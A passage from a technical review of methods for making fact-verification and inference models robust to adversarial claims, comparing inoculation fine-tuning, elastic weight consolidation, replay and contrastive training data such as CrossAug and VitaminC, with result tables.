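ESIM also closed the gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that it could have done this with a shortcut, answering "contradiction" if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", "neutral" if the second sentence contains either phrase, and "entailment" if only the first does. These rules label 82% of the examples correctly without comparing any numbers. In question answering, a model recovered about 60% of its lost score after 400 examples, probably by ignoring the last sentence of each passage,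 where the attacker had always put the misleading text.

### Inoculating FEVER verifiers

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos applied the method to claim verifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and two versions of ESIM. One version of ESIM used GloVe word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and the other used ELMo vectors, which depend on context. They fine-tuned each model on the 708 development pairs of the second symmetric set and tested it on the other 712 pairs. For comparison, they also trained each model from the beginning on the full FEVER training data with the 708 pairs added. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, first on ordinary FEVER claims and then on the symmetric test pairs.

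| Verifier | Ordinary training | Merged data | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | 79.9% / 68.4% | 79.6% / 69.4% | 70.8% / 74.2% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 80.2% / 64.0% | 80.3% / 66.5% | 76.5% / 68.7% |
| BERT | 86.9% / 74.8% | 86.9% / 79.2% | 78.8% / 87.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.1% / 78.3% | 88.1% / 87.0% | 82.5% / 91.0% |

Fine-tuning raised BERT's symmetric score by 12.3 points, far more than reweighting or the product of experts had gained in repeated runs. It took under two and a half minutes on one graphics card, although people first had to write the pairs. BERT got about 88 more of the 712 symmetric pairs right, but its score on ordinary claims fell by 8.1 points, which would mean about 1,600 more errors on a set the size of FEVER's development data.

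Merging the pairs into the training data raised BERT's score by only 4.4 points, though it did not lower accuracy on the original data. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the smaller gain to dilution, because the pairs make up less than 1% of the merged data and cues still help on the rest. RoBERTa gained 8.7 points from merging, compared with 12.7 from fine-tuning, and also lost no accuracy on the original data.

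RoBERTa's results also make the diagnosis less clear. Its ordinary score fell after fine-tuning, which by Liu and colleagues' criteria suggests a conflict between the two datasets. Merging the same 708 pairs into the training data nearly closed the gap and left the ordinary score unchanged, which suggests that FEVER had simply lacked such cases. The outcome therefore depends on how the examples are added to training, as well as on the model and the attack.

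Accuracy on ordinary claims might have fallen less with other settings. Thorne and Vlachos chose the learning rate and number of passes by cross-validation on the 708 pairs alone, so they did not select for accuracy on FEVER.

Other models show the same trade-off. *ProoFVer* (2021) reports that KGAT, a claim verifier that links evidence sentences in a graph, rose from 65.7% to 84.9% on the symmetric test after fine-tuning on the same symmetric development pairs, but fell from 86.0% to 76.7% on FEVER. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested a model that checks statements against tables. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved its score on such examples and lowered its score on the original tests.

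### The missing third label

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of accuracy on an original task after further training on other data. It happens because the further training changes weights that the original task depends on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that training on a mix of data from both tasks avoids the problem, since the network then adjusts its weights for both at once.

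A shift in the labels is part of the reason FEVER verifiers forget. The symmetric pairs have no "not enough information" examples, so during fine-tuning a verifier can reduce its loss on every pair just by giving that label a lower probability. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to this shift, and *ProoFVer* gives the same main explanation.

If the three labels are equally common in the ordinary test data, a verifier that never answered "not enough information" could score at most 66.7%. Fine-tuned BERT scored 78.8%, so it must still have recognised at least 36% of the claims with that label. Thorne and Vlachos report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how much of the loss came from those claims.

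The missing label can also inflate the gain, because a verifier that learns to avoid predicting it will score higher on the symmetric test without getting better at comparing claims with evidence.

Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned ESIM on inference examples built around antonyms, all labeled "contradiction". ESIM reached almost perfect accuracy on new antonym examples, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell to just above chance. It had learned to answer "contradiction" to everything, which went undetected on the antonym test because that answer was always right there.

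The ProoFVer verifier lost less accuracy on FEVER after fine-tuning, dropping only 2.7 points, from 89.1% to 86.4%. This may be because it writes a short proof comparing phrases in the claim with the evidence, and fixed rules turn the proof into a label, rather than choosing a label directly. It also had less to learn, since it already scored 81.7% on the symmetric test and gained only 4.2 points.

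### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to let a network learn a new task while protecting the weights that matter most for the old one. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here *θᵢ** is the value of weight *i* after the original training, *θᵢ* is its current value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. *Fᵢ* measures the weight's importance to the original task. It comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in a weight affect the model's output probabilities.

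Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. If the attack examples pull on a weight with a constant force *g*, the weight settles where the spring pulls back equally hard, at a distance of *g*/(λ*Fᵢ*) from its old value. A weight that is 100 times as important therefore moves one hundredth as far under the same pull. A plain L2 penalty, as Thorne and Vlachos use the term, sets every *Fᵢ* to 1, so all the springs are equally stiff.

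The next table again gives accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims followed by accuracy on the symmetric test.

| Verifier | Fine-tuning | With L2 | With EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | 70.8% / 74.2% | 73.3% / 73.3% | 74.6% / 73.2% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 76.5% / 68.7% | 73.7% / 70.3% | 78.1% / 69.2% |
| BERT | 78.8% / 87.1% | 79.9% / 86.7% | 82.2% / 85.1% |
| RoBERTa | 82.5% / 91.0% | 83.1% / 91.0% | 85.1% / 89.6% |

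EWC reduced forgetting but did not prevent it. With EWC, BERT lost 4.7 points on ordinary FEVER claims instead of 8.1, and gained 10.3 points on the symmetric pairs instead of 12.3. In the antonym experiment, EWC kept accuracy on the attack almost perfect and reduced the loss on MNLI.

Compared with L2, EWC preserved more accuracy on ordinary claims for all four verifiers but scored slightly lower on the symmetric pairs. These results don't show which penalty is better, because the balance between the two scores also depends on how strong each penalty is. BERT's results with L2 are close to those without any penalty, which is consistent with a weak penalty. In *ProoFVer*'s experiments, L2 had a much larger effect, raising KGAT's FEVER accuracy from 76.7% to 79.9% but cutting its symmetric score from 84.9% to 73.3%.

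EWC also preserves bad habits along with good ones, because weights that carry FEVER cues such as "did not" count as important to the original task. Protecting these weights may be one reason the symmetric score drops.

Thorne and Vlachos's estimate of importance may have weakened the method slightly. The exact calculation squares the gradient for every possible label and weights the results by the model's probabilities. To save time, they used only the correct label, on a sample of 2,000 FEVER examples. This shortcut gives little weight to examples that the model already gets right with confidence. If a two-label model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the exact importance of that label's raw score is 0.0099, but the shortcut gives 0.0001.

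*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared the two calculations on image classification. They performed equally well on an easy benchmark. On a harder one, the exact version scored 84.9% and the shortcut 83.3%, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. A claim verifier has only three labels, so it could use the exact version with little extra computation.

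### Trade-off curves

Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned BERT and ESIM with many settings, because a single pair of scores shows only one possible balance between learning and forgetting. They plotted accuracy on FEVER against accuracy on the symmetric pairs, and for each method drew a curve through the runs that no other run beat on both scores. The curve for EWC lay above the one for ordinary fine-tuning, so EWC lost less accuracy on FEVER for the same gain on the symmetric pairs.

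The comparison somewhat favours EWC. Thorne and Vlachos tried ordinary fine-tuning with three learning rates, but they tried EWC with those three rates combined with ten penalty strengths, so EWC had more chances of a lucky result. They did not plot a curve for L2, which would have been the fairest way to compare the L2 and EWC penalties.

They also combined fine-tuning with the methods of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, using a product of experts for BERT and the debiased focal loss for ESIM. They report that the combinations improved accuracy on both FEVER and the symmetric pairs, probably because a verifier trained against a claim-only model already relies less on cues, so fine-tuning has less to undo. The product of experts was also easier to use because its results were stable across settings, while some settings of the focal loss lowered both scores.

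Such curves remain a standard way to study forgetting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare language models across about 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

### Replaying the original data

For large language models, the more practical remedy for forgetting has become replay, which mixes examples of the old task into the new training data. *MSSR* (2026) explains that methods like EWC need reliable importance estimates for billions of weights, while replay changes only the data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found heavy forgetting even with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Approximate replay reduced the forgetting about threefold without hindering the new learning.

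In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) almost eliminated forgetting, even without the original data. They had the model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text. This worked less well for small models trained on so much data that they had little spare capacity.

Replay would restore the missing "not enough information" label when fine-tuning a FEVER verifier. Developers could train on equal numbers of symmetric pairs and ordinary claims, including claims with that label, to avoid both the label shift and the dilution of a full merge. A similar mix worked for numerical claims in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. After training on equal numbers of original and altered claims, an 8-billion-parameter model was 93.2% accurate on unaltered true claims, compared with 95.8% after clean fine-tuning.

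### New examples of the same attack

Even without forgetting, a high score after inoculation would not show that a verifier resists other attacks. Both halves of the symmetric set come from one procedure, so any regularity it leaves in the training pairs is probably in the test pairs too. Fine-tuned BERT's 87.1% shows that a few hundred examples can largely repair a known weakness. Thorne and Vlachos did not test their verifiers on a held-out attack, so the result does not show how the verifiers would handle a disguised date or a claim that needs several pieces of evidence.

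In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) showed that such a test can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT on inference pairs such as "lasted more than 7 years" and "lasted more than 2 years". When training and test numbers came from the same wide range, BERT eventually became almost perfect. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, that would indicate a gap in the original data. But when the team trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. BERT had apparently memorised how particular numbers compare instead of learning the general rule.

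The same team found better transfer for a grammatical pattern, the change from "I baked him a cake" to "I baked a cake for him". BERT handled verbs it had not seen in fine-tuning, so inoculation can teach something more general than its examples. However, training on simple sentences worked less well for complex ones.

*ProoFVer* includes a somewhat broader test for claim verification. After fine-tuning on the symmetric data and 2,100 claims from the FEVER 2.0 competition, its verifier scored 82.8% on 766 other claims. These cover many kinds of attack, but they come from the same competition as the training claims. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay's verifier had scored 82.5% after training on a large contrastive dataset and none of the competition's claims. The two verifiers differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it shows that a verifier could score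 nearly as well without training on those attacks.

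## Adding contrastive examples to the training data

Fine-tuning on a few hundred attack examples fixes a known weakness but often lowers accuracy on ordinary claims. Other researchers instead added large numbers of contrastive pairs to the main training data. The two examples in each pair are nearly identical but have different labels, so a verifier must detect the small difference to label both correctly.

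### Why contrastive pairs remove the reward for cues

Suppose the training data contain the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A model that reads only the claim has to give "supported" the same probability *p* both times. With two labels, its total loss is

$$-\ln p-\ln(1-p)$$

The lowest possible loss from the claim alone is 2 ln 2, about 1.39, which the model reaches at *p* = 0.5. A model that reads only the claim therefore does no better than guessing. At *p* = 0.5, the supported example pushes the score for "supported" up by 0.5 and the refuted example pushes it down by 0.5. These pushes cancel out for anything the two examples share, including phrases nobody has identified as cues and facts the model memorised in pretraining. The model can lower the loss further only by using the evidence, which is all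 that differs between the examples.

When two examples have the same evidence but different claims and labels, a model cannot classify both correctly from the evidence alone. Pairing each of two claims with each of two evidence texts, as in the symmetric test set, also keeps it from relying on the claim alone. Reweighting can only rebalance counterexamples already in the data, whereas this method creates new ones. It does not remove cues in how the claim and evidence relate, such as the number of words they share, which can still differ between the two labels.

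### CrossAug: generating the pairs automatically

CrossAug, a method by Lee and colleagues, builds groups of four claim-evidence pairs without human writers. It starts from a supported FEVER claim, such as "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed over 30 days", and its evidence. BART, a text-generating model that the team fine-tuned on pairs of claims and their negative versions, changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days" in the claim. CrossAug then makes the same replacement in the evidence. The original evidence supports the original claim and refutes the new one, and the edited evidence does the reverse.

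If more than three words of the claim change, the program does not edit the evidence and keeps only the new claim paired with the original evidence, labelled "refuted". The method added about 58 new examples for every 100 original ones. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over five runs.

| Training data or method | FEVER development set | Symmetric set | Adversarial set | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
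| FEVER only | 86.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% | 40.8% |
| FEVER plus paraphrased claims | 84.3% | 59.0% | 52.5% | 40.6% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 65.3% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.7% | 61.0% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| CrossAug, edited evidence only | 85.9% | 67.1% | 51.5% | 43.7% |
| CrossAug, full method | 85.3% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 44.2% |

CrossAug gained 10.1 points on the symmetric set, mostly from edited evidence, which gives the same claim a second label. On the adversarial set it gained only 2.1 points. Paraphrasing claims without changing their labels gained 2.9 points there, so CrossAug's adversarial gain may come from more varied wording, with little from the contrast between examples. In Xu and colleagues' two-label experiment, CrossAug did not improve performance on the adversarial set.

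CrossAug's editing method may explain the difference. It puts the same replacement phrase into the claim and the evidence, so a verifier can label all four examples correctly by checking whether the claim's phrase appears word for word in the evidence. This shortcut also works on many symmetric pairs, but it fails on claims that express a fact in different words from the evidence.

CrossAug was most useful when training data were scarce. On the symmetric set, a verifier trained with CrossAug on only 2,427 FEVER examples beat one trained on the full dataset without augmentation. The product of experts gained little or nothing on that set with so few examples. Wang and colleagues compared IBADR's 70.0% on the symmetric set with CrossAug's published 68.9%, but their ordinary BERT scored 2.2 points lower than CrossAug's, so IBADR's gain was larger than the 1.1-point gap suggests.

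### VitaminC: pairs from Wikipedia's revisions

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay found a natural source of contrastive evidence in Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new sentences are almost the same but support different claims. For example, one edit changed the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there had been more than 400 confirmed cases, and the new one supports it.

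The team collected about 200 million revisions from the 5,000 most-viewed English articles, the articles linked from those, every article used in FEVER, and all articles on COVID-19. A BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to contain a factual change. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them (35%) and rejected edits that only changed the wording, such as replacing "stringent" with "drastic".

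Seventy native English speakers then wrote two claims for each factual edit where they could. The old sentence had to support one claim and refute the other, and the new sentence had to do the opposite. If no contradiction was possible, they used "not enough information" in place of "refuted". They were asked to avoid copying exact phrases and numbers, so that word overlap would not reveal the label. In the German example, the number 400 appears in neither sentence.

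This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 came from FEVER claims, for which annotators invented contrary evidence and a matching new claim. The full dataset, VitaminC, has 488,904 pairs. In a check of 2,000 pairs, four annotators reached an agreement score of 0.71, compared with a comparable figure of 0.68 for FEVER, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

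As intended, the pairing kept classifiers from predicting the label from cues in the claim alone. A classifier trained only on claims from the Wikipedia revisions scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported". The part of the data based on FEVER rules out such cues by design, as the symmetric set does.

### Results on three attack sets

The team trained two sizes of ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares weights across its layers. All the verifiers received the same number of training updates, so extra training time does not explain the differences. The attack columns show accuracy on the supported and refuted FEVER 2.0 claims, the symmetric set and the trigger claims.

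| Verifier | Training data | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | Symmetric | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | FEVER | 95.1% | 62.0% | 81.2% | 3.3% |
| ALBERT-base | VitaminC | 74.6% | 71.4% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| ALBERT-base | FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 68.8% | 91.6% | 72.0% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER | 96.5% | 72.6% | 87.1% | 32.8% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | VitaminC | 76.0% | 82.5% | 94.8% | 67.2% |
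| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1% | 80.9% | 94.8% | 65.6% |

Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data improved both verifiers on all three attack sets. It lowered accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by only 0.42 points for the larger verifier and 0.83 for the smaller one. The paper's headline figure of a 10-point gain on adversarial claims matches the gain for the larger verifier trained on VitaminC alone, which had only 76% accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims. Training that verifier on both datasets produced a gain of 8.4 points.

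The FEVER-based third of VitaminC was built with the same method as the symmetric set, starting from FEVER claims, so the symmetric set is not a held-out attack for verifiers trained on VitaminC. Their high scores on it show that they learned from examples of this kind, much as verifiers fine-tuned on symmetric pairs did.

The FEVER 2.0 claims are a better test because competing teams wrote them by many methods, none of the claims were used in training, and the researchers chose when to stop training by accuracy on ordinary development data. With contrastive examples in its training data, the larger verifier got 620 of the 766 claims right, up from 556, a gain of about 8 percentage points. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, even if the two versions had answered separate samples of this size. BERT also improved, from 52.1% to 64.8%, so the result does not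 depend on one model.

As with fine-tuning on symmetric pairs, some of this gain may come from the model answering "not enough information" less often. That label is never correct on this version of the FEVER 2.0 set, and only about 14% of VitaminC's pairs have it. The paper does not break down the errors by label, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The trigger claims are also a held-out attack, but the results on them are too erratic to support a firm conclusion. ALBERT-base scored 3.3% when trained on FEVER and 86.7% when trained on VitaminC, while BERT scored 69.9% when trained on FEVER alone. Adding VitaminC raised BERT's score by only 2.7 points, or 5 of the 186 claims. ALBERT-xlarge scored 72.6% when trained on the inference dataset MNLI, without any fact-checking data, which was higher than its score when trained on FEVER and VitaminC.

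The set's 7-point margin of error cannot explain jumps this large. They must reflect differences between the trained models, perhaps in which label each one tends to predict when a claim is oddly worded. The figures may also contain an error. Every other trigger score in the paper corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 186, but 3.33% and 86.67% do not.

Adding VitaminC to FEVER in training also raised ALBERT-xlarge's accuracy on ANLI, a set of inference examples that crowd-workers wrote over three rounds to fool models, from 36.0% to 40.3%. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so the verifier remained weak against these adversarial examples.

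### More adversarial data or a larger model

Any large collection of difficult examples might have helped as much as contrastive pairs. To test this, Schuster and colleagues added ANLI's training examples to FEVER instead of VitaminC's. The table shows ALBERT-xlarge's accuracy after this and other additions. They report the ANLI results only as whole numbers.

| Added to FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | Symmetric | Triggers |
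|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6% | 87.1% | 32.8% |
| MNLI | 70.0% | 89.8% | 43.6% |
| ANLI | 73% | 91% | 34% |
| VitaminC | 80.9% | 94.8% | 65.6% |

ANLI helped on the symmetric set but made almost no difference on the other two, so writing examples to fool a model was not enough to protect against other attacks. MNLI raised the symmetric score but lowered the FEVER 2.0 score. The comparison does not prove that the pairing caused the difference, because VitaminC also resembles FEVER more closely than ANLI and MNLI do in subject matter and style.

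Using a larger model helped about as much as adding contrastive data. With FEVER as the only training data, ALBERT-xlarge scored 10.6 points higher than ALBERT-base on the FEVER 2.0 claims. Adding VitaminC raised the smaller model's score by 6.8 points and the larger model's by 8.4, so the larger model still benefited from the contrastive data. On the symmetric set, adding VitaminC to ALBERT-base's training data raised its score by 10.4 points, while switching to the larger model raised the score by only 5.9.

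The team also tried GPT-3, a far larger language model from 2020, with six examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Given evidence that Beaverton had an estimated 86,205 inhabitants, GPT-3 labeled the claim that fewer than 90,000 people lived there as false. It labeled claims about the population as true only when they repeated the exact number. This was an exploratory test on a few examples, and current models are much stronger.

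### RACE: claims that need several pieces of evidence

CrossAug's word replacement fails when a claim depends on several texts. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that the 1997 rookie of the year in CART racing drives a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series. One text identifies the rookie as Patrick Carpentier, and another gives his car. His name connects the two texts but does not appear in the claim, so a program that looks only for words changed in the claim will never edit it.

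Their method, RACE, makes new examples from supported claims in four steps:

1. An explanation model marks the words in the evidence that determine the label.
2. An editor replaces dates, places and numbers among those words with others from the dataset, and swaps people or organisations within the example. It makes each change in every text where the name or number occurs. A verifier then checks that the edited evidence refutes the original claim.
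3. A text generator writes ten candidate claims that the edited evidence supports. Each has to mention at least one of the marked names or numbers from every text.
4. A verifier discards candidates whose label against the original evidence has not flipped. From the rest, the program keeps the one most similar to the original claim.

For refuted claims, RACE skips the editing and writes a new claim that the original evidence supports. In both cases, the main training examples pair a new claim with the original evidence, so they discourage reading only the evidence more directly than they discourage reading only the claim.

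Zhu and colleagues added the resulting examples to HoVER, a dataset of claims that need several Wikipedia articles to verify, and trained RoBERTa on the mixture. They then tested the model on other datasets, including PubHealth, a collection of public-health claims.

| Training data | FEVER | PubHealth | Fool Me Twice | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVER only | 76.7% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 67.1% |
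| HoVER and CrossAug examples | 65.9% | 39.2% | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| HoVER and ChatGPT's examples | 77.8% | 45.0% | 50.7% | 68.1% |
| HoVER and RACE examples | 78.1% | 56.6% | 61.2% | 67.7% |

With the language model T5-large as its generator, RACE improved accuracy on five of the eight outside datasets, made no difference on one and lowered accuracy on two. Most changes were under 3 points. The results depended heavily on the generator, and with BART instead, accuracy on VitaminC fell to 59.5%. The team did not test RACE on the FEVER 2.0 claims or the triggers, so its resistance to those attacks is unknown.

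CrossAug's poor results here probably reflect bad labels more than a flaw in contrastive training. According to a classifier trained on HoVER, only 31% of its new claims had actually changed label, compared with 94% for RACE. RACE's figure is inflated because a similar model had already filtered its claims, but it was 84% even before filtering. A claim with the correct label can still make little sense. For example, RACE turned a claim about *Four Weddings and a Funeral* into one about a 1948 comedy directed by Marmalade Atkins, a fictional character.

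RACE records which words it changed, which shows where claim and evidence conflict, so *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) later used it to produce training data for large language models. Neither CrossAug nor RACE produces examples labelled "not enough information". *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) had addressed that label before RACE by training verifiers to recognise when evidence is incomplete. This improved macro-F1 for judging whether evidence is sufficient by up to 16.83 points, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*.

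### The case for counterfactual data

Outside fact verification, researchers call examples like these counterfactual data. An editor changes an example only as much as necessary to flip its label, and the model trains on both versions. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether this helps on unfamiliar data.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) explains why adding contrastive examples should help. In film reviews, the word "horror" often occurs with negative opinions, so a classifier learns to treat it as negative. When an editor turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one, "horror" stays in the text and now appears with both labels. Classifiers trained on such reviews also did better on tweets and on product and restaurant reviews.

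The paper uses a small linear model to explain why classifiers pick up such words. In the model, one feature determines the label and a second is merely correlated with the first. If the classifier can measure the first feature exactly, it ignores the second. If that measurement is noisy, the second feature adds information and gets some weight. With every variance and every effect set to 1, the first feature gets a weight of 0.6 and the second gets 0.2. For a claim verifier, the first feature is hard to measure because it requires comparing two texts, while the second is an easily detected cue such as "did not".

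They tested this by replacing words in the training data with random ones. When they replaced the words that people had marked as deciding the label, the accuracy of BERT trained for natural language inference fell by 21.3 to 31.5 points on other datasets. Replacing the remaining words lowered it by only 2.3 to 5.5 points. This supports the idea that people can identify the words that matter, although replacing the rest did not improve the model on new inference data.

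### When counterfactual data fails to generalise

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 inference examples, most of them edited versions of 1,700 originals, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The edited set gave no advantage on MNLI. Training on it did work better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edited examples helped as extra data, but no more than ordinary examples would have. One likely reason is that edited examples repeat most of the original text. The edited set contained only about 70% as many different four-word phrases as the ordinary set.

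RoBERTa did worse on the "and false is not true" attack from the inoculation experiments when trained with the edited data than with the 1,700 originals alone. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that editing had increased the share of contradictions among examples with a negation word, which probably explains the result. People who had to reverse a label often added "not", the same habit that produced the cues in FEVER. CrossAug's full groups of four and VitaminC guard against this by also giving each new claim evidence that supports it.

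Joshi and He also identify a problem that crossing does not solve. Suppose an editor turns "two children are eating" into "two children are drinking", which contradicts a text about two children eating pizza. The number is the same in both versions, so its effects on training cancel out, as they do for a misleading cue. A model trained only on such edits learns to check the verb and may miss the error when "two" becomes "three".

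In their mathematical model, several independent features legitimately determine the label, but the editors change only some of them. Under simplifying assumptions, augmentation increases the error if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the total signal strength. They also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 inference examples with one kind of real edit and tested it on several kinds, and the results were consistent with this.

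| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words helped with the same kind of edit and hurt with every other kind shown. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category includes many of the others. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training with replaced words improved accuracy on all four unseen kinds of edit, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 examples in those training sets were edited, which may have kept the model from concentrating on one kind of change.

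### More varied edits and other replies

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He confirmed this: accuracy on MNLI rose as they added one kind of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that freer rewrites generalised better than minimal edits in sentiment classification, as long as they stayed fairly close to the original.

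The amount of edited data also affects accuracy. In *CREST* (2023), adding generated counterfactuals equal to 4% of a film-review dataset's size improved accuracy on every outside test set. At 85%, accuracy on those sets began to fall.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) accept the criticism and, in *PairCFR*, add a second loss to the usual training loss. It makes the model's internal representations more similar for examples with the same label and less similar for examples with different labels. Each example is compared with many unrelated ones as well as its edited partner, so the model has to use more than the edited words. The method beat the alternatives on three of four outside datasets for both sentiment and inference, though some gains were slight.

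For claim verification, the best counterevidence is an experiment in the VitaminC paper, which also held the amount of data constant. The paper trained verifiers on 100,000 supported and refuted examples, drawn in varying proportions from FEVER and VitaminC. Over three runs per mixture, accuracy on both the FEVER 2.0 claims and the symmetric set rose with VitaminC's share. Contrastive data therefore beat the same amount of ordinary data on a held-out attack, unlike in Huang and colleagues' inference experiment. The reason may be the variety of VitaminC's edits, which come from many thousands of real revisions. But about half of the claims based on those revisions concern quantities, which is why later researchers used VitaminC to study numerical edits. Joshi and He's results suggest that protection will be weaker against kinds of change that the dataset rarely contains.

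## Training on some kinds of numerical edit and testing on others

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026), Peter Aarnes and Vinay Setty ran a test much like Joshi and He's, but on claim verifiers. They made six kinds of edit to the numbers in real claims and trained models on all six, on only one, or on all but one. They then measured the models' accuracy on every kind. This is the most direct test so far of whether adversarial fine-tuning protects a verifier against a kind of attack it wasn't trained on.

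### Six ways to edit a number

The claims came from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 15,514 claims about quantities and dates collected from 45 fact-checking organisations. About 58% are false, because fact-checkers concentrate on false information. The 2026 study used 264 true and 615 false claims for testing. Each came with gold evidence, typically a document of about 535 words, from which the two researchers had removed any summary of the verdict.

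The six edits come from *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), an earlier study of models without special training. The table gives an example of each edit and the number of true test claims it made false.

| Kind of edit | Original wording | Edit that keeps the claim true | Edit that makes it false | Claims made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | fell to 3.5% | fell to three point five percent | fell to thirty-five percent | 216 |
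| Approximation | matched 50 years | matched about 50 years | matched about 5 years | 139 |
| Range | over 30 million filed | over 25–35 million filed | over 10–15 million filed | 190 |
| Random replacement | fell by 12 points | none | fell by 47 points | 216 |
| Negation | quarterly earnings was 5% | none | quarterly earnings was −5% | 52 |
| Masking | rate of 3.5% | none | rate of #### | 216 |

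No edit turns a false claim into a true one, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting a number may not make it true. So only label-preserving edits can show whether a verifier rejects every altered claim, and three of the six kinds of edit include no label-preserving examples.

The models are open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the fixed original weights to four bits each. In most versions of the training data, half the examples were unaltered and half edited. Every score comes from a single training run.

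### Accuracy on altered numbers

The table gives average accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model on true claims after editing.

| Training | Label-flipping edits | Label-preserving edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 8.7% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, all six kinds | 97.7% | 91.4% |

Fine-tuning on clean data made the model much worse at catching numerical edits. It still answered "true" for more than nine in ten of the true claims that an edit had made false. According to the paper, ordinary training teaches a model to accept a claim because of how it reads instead of checking it against the evidence.

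The evidence may also have contributed. One sample of evidence in Aarnes and Setty's 2025 prompts appears to be a fact-checker's article that opens by quoting the claim. The tone of such an article can reveal the verdict even without a summary. Editing the claim leaves the article unchanged, so a model that had learned to judge claims by the article's tone would make this mistake. Neither study tested for this shortcut.

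Training on all six kinds of edit fixed the problem at every model size. Accuracy on label-flipping edits was about 88% for the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and about 98% for those with 4 and 8 billion. Leaving unaltered claims out of the training data worked slightly better, with accuracy of 98.7% on label-flipping edits and 94.5% on label-preserving ones. A technique that trains only 20 vectors placed before the input reached just 35.8% on label-flipping edits, although the researchers did not tune its settings separately.

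These results show that a model can learn to handle the kinds of edit it was trained on. The next table gives accuracy when one kind was left out of training and the model was tested on the label-flipping version of that kind.

| Kind of edit | No training | Clean fine-tuning | Training on the other five kinds | Training on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 85.1% | 8.6% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
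| Range | 82.4% | 9.5% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Random replacement | 87.0% | 12.5% | 94.0% | 99.5% |
| Negation | 27.3% | 7.7% | 67.3% | 98.1% |
| Digits to words | 69.6% | 7.4% | 62.0% | 96.3% |
| Masking | 8.9% | 5.6% | 13.4% | 100% |

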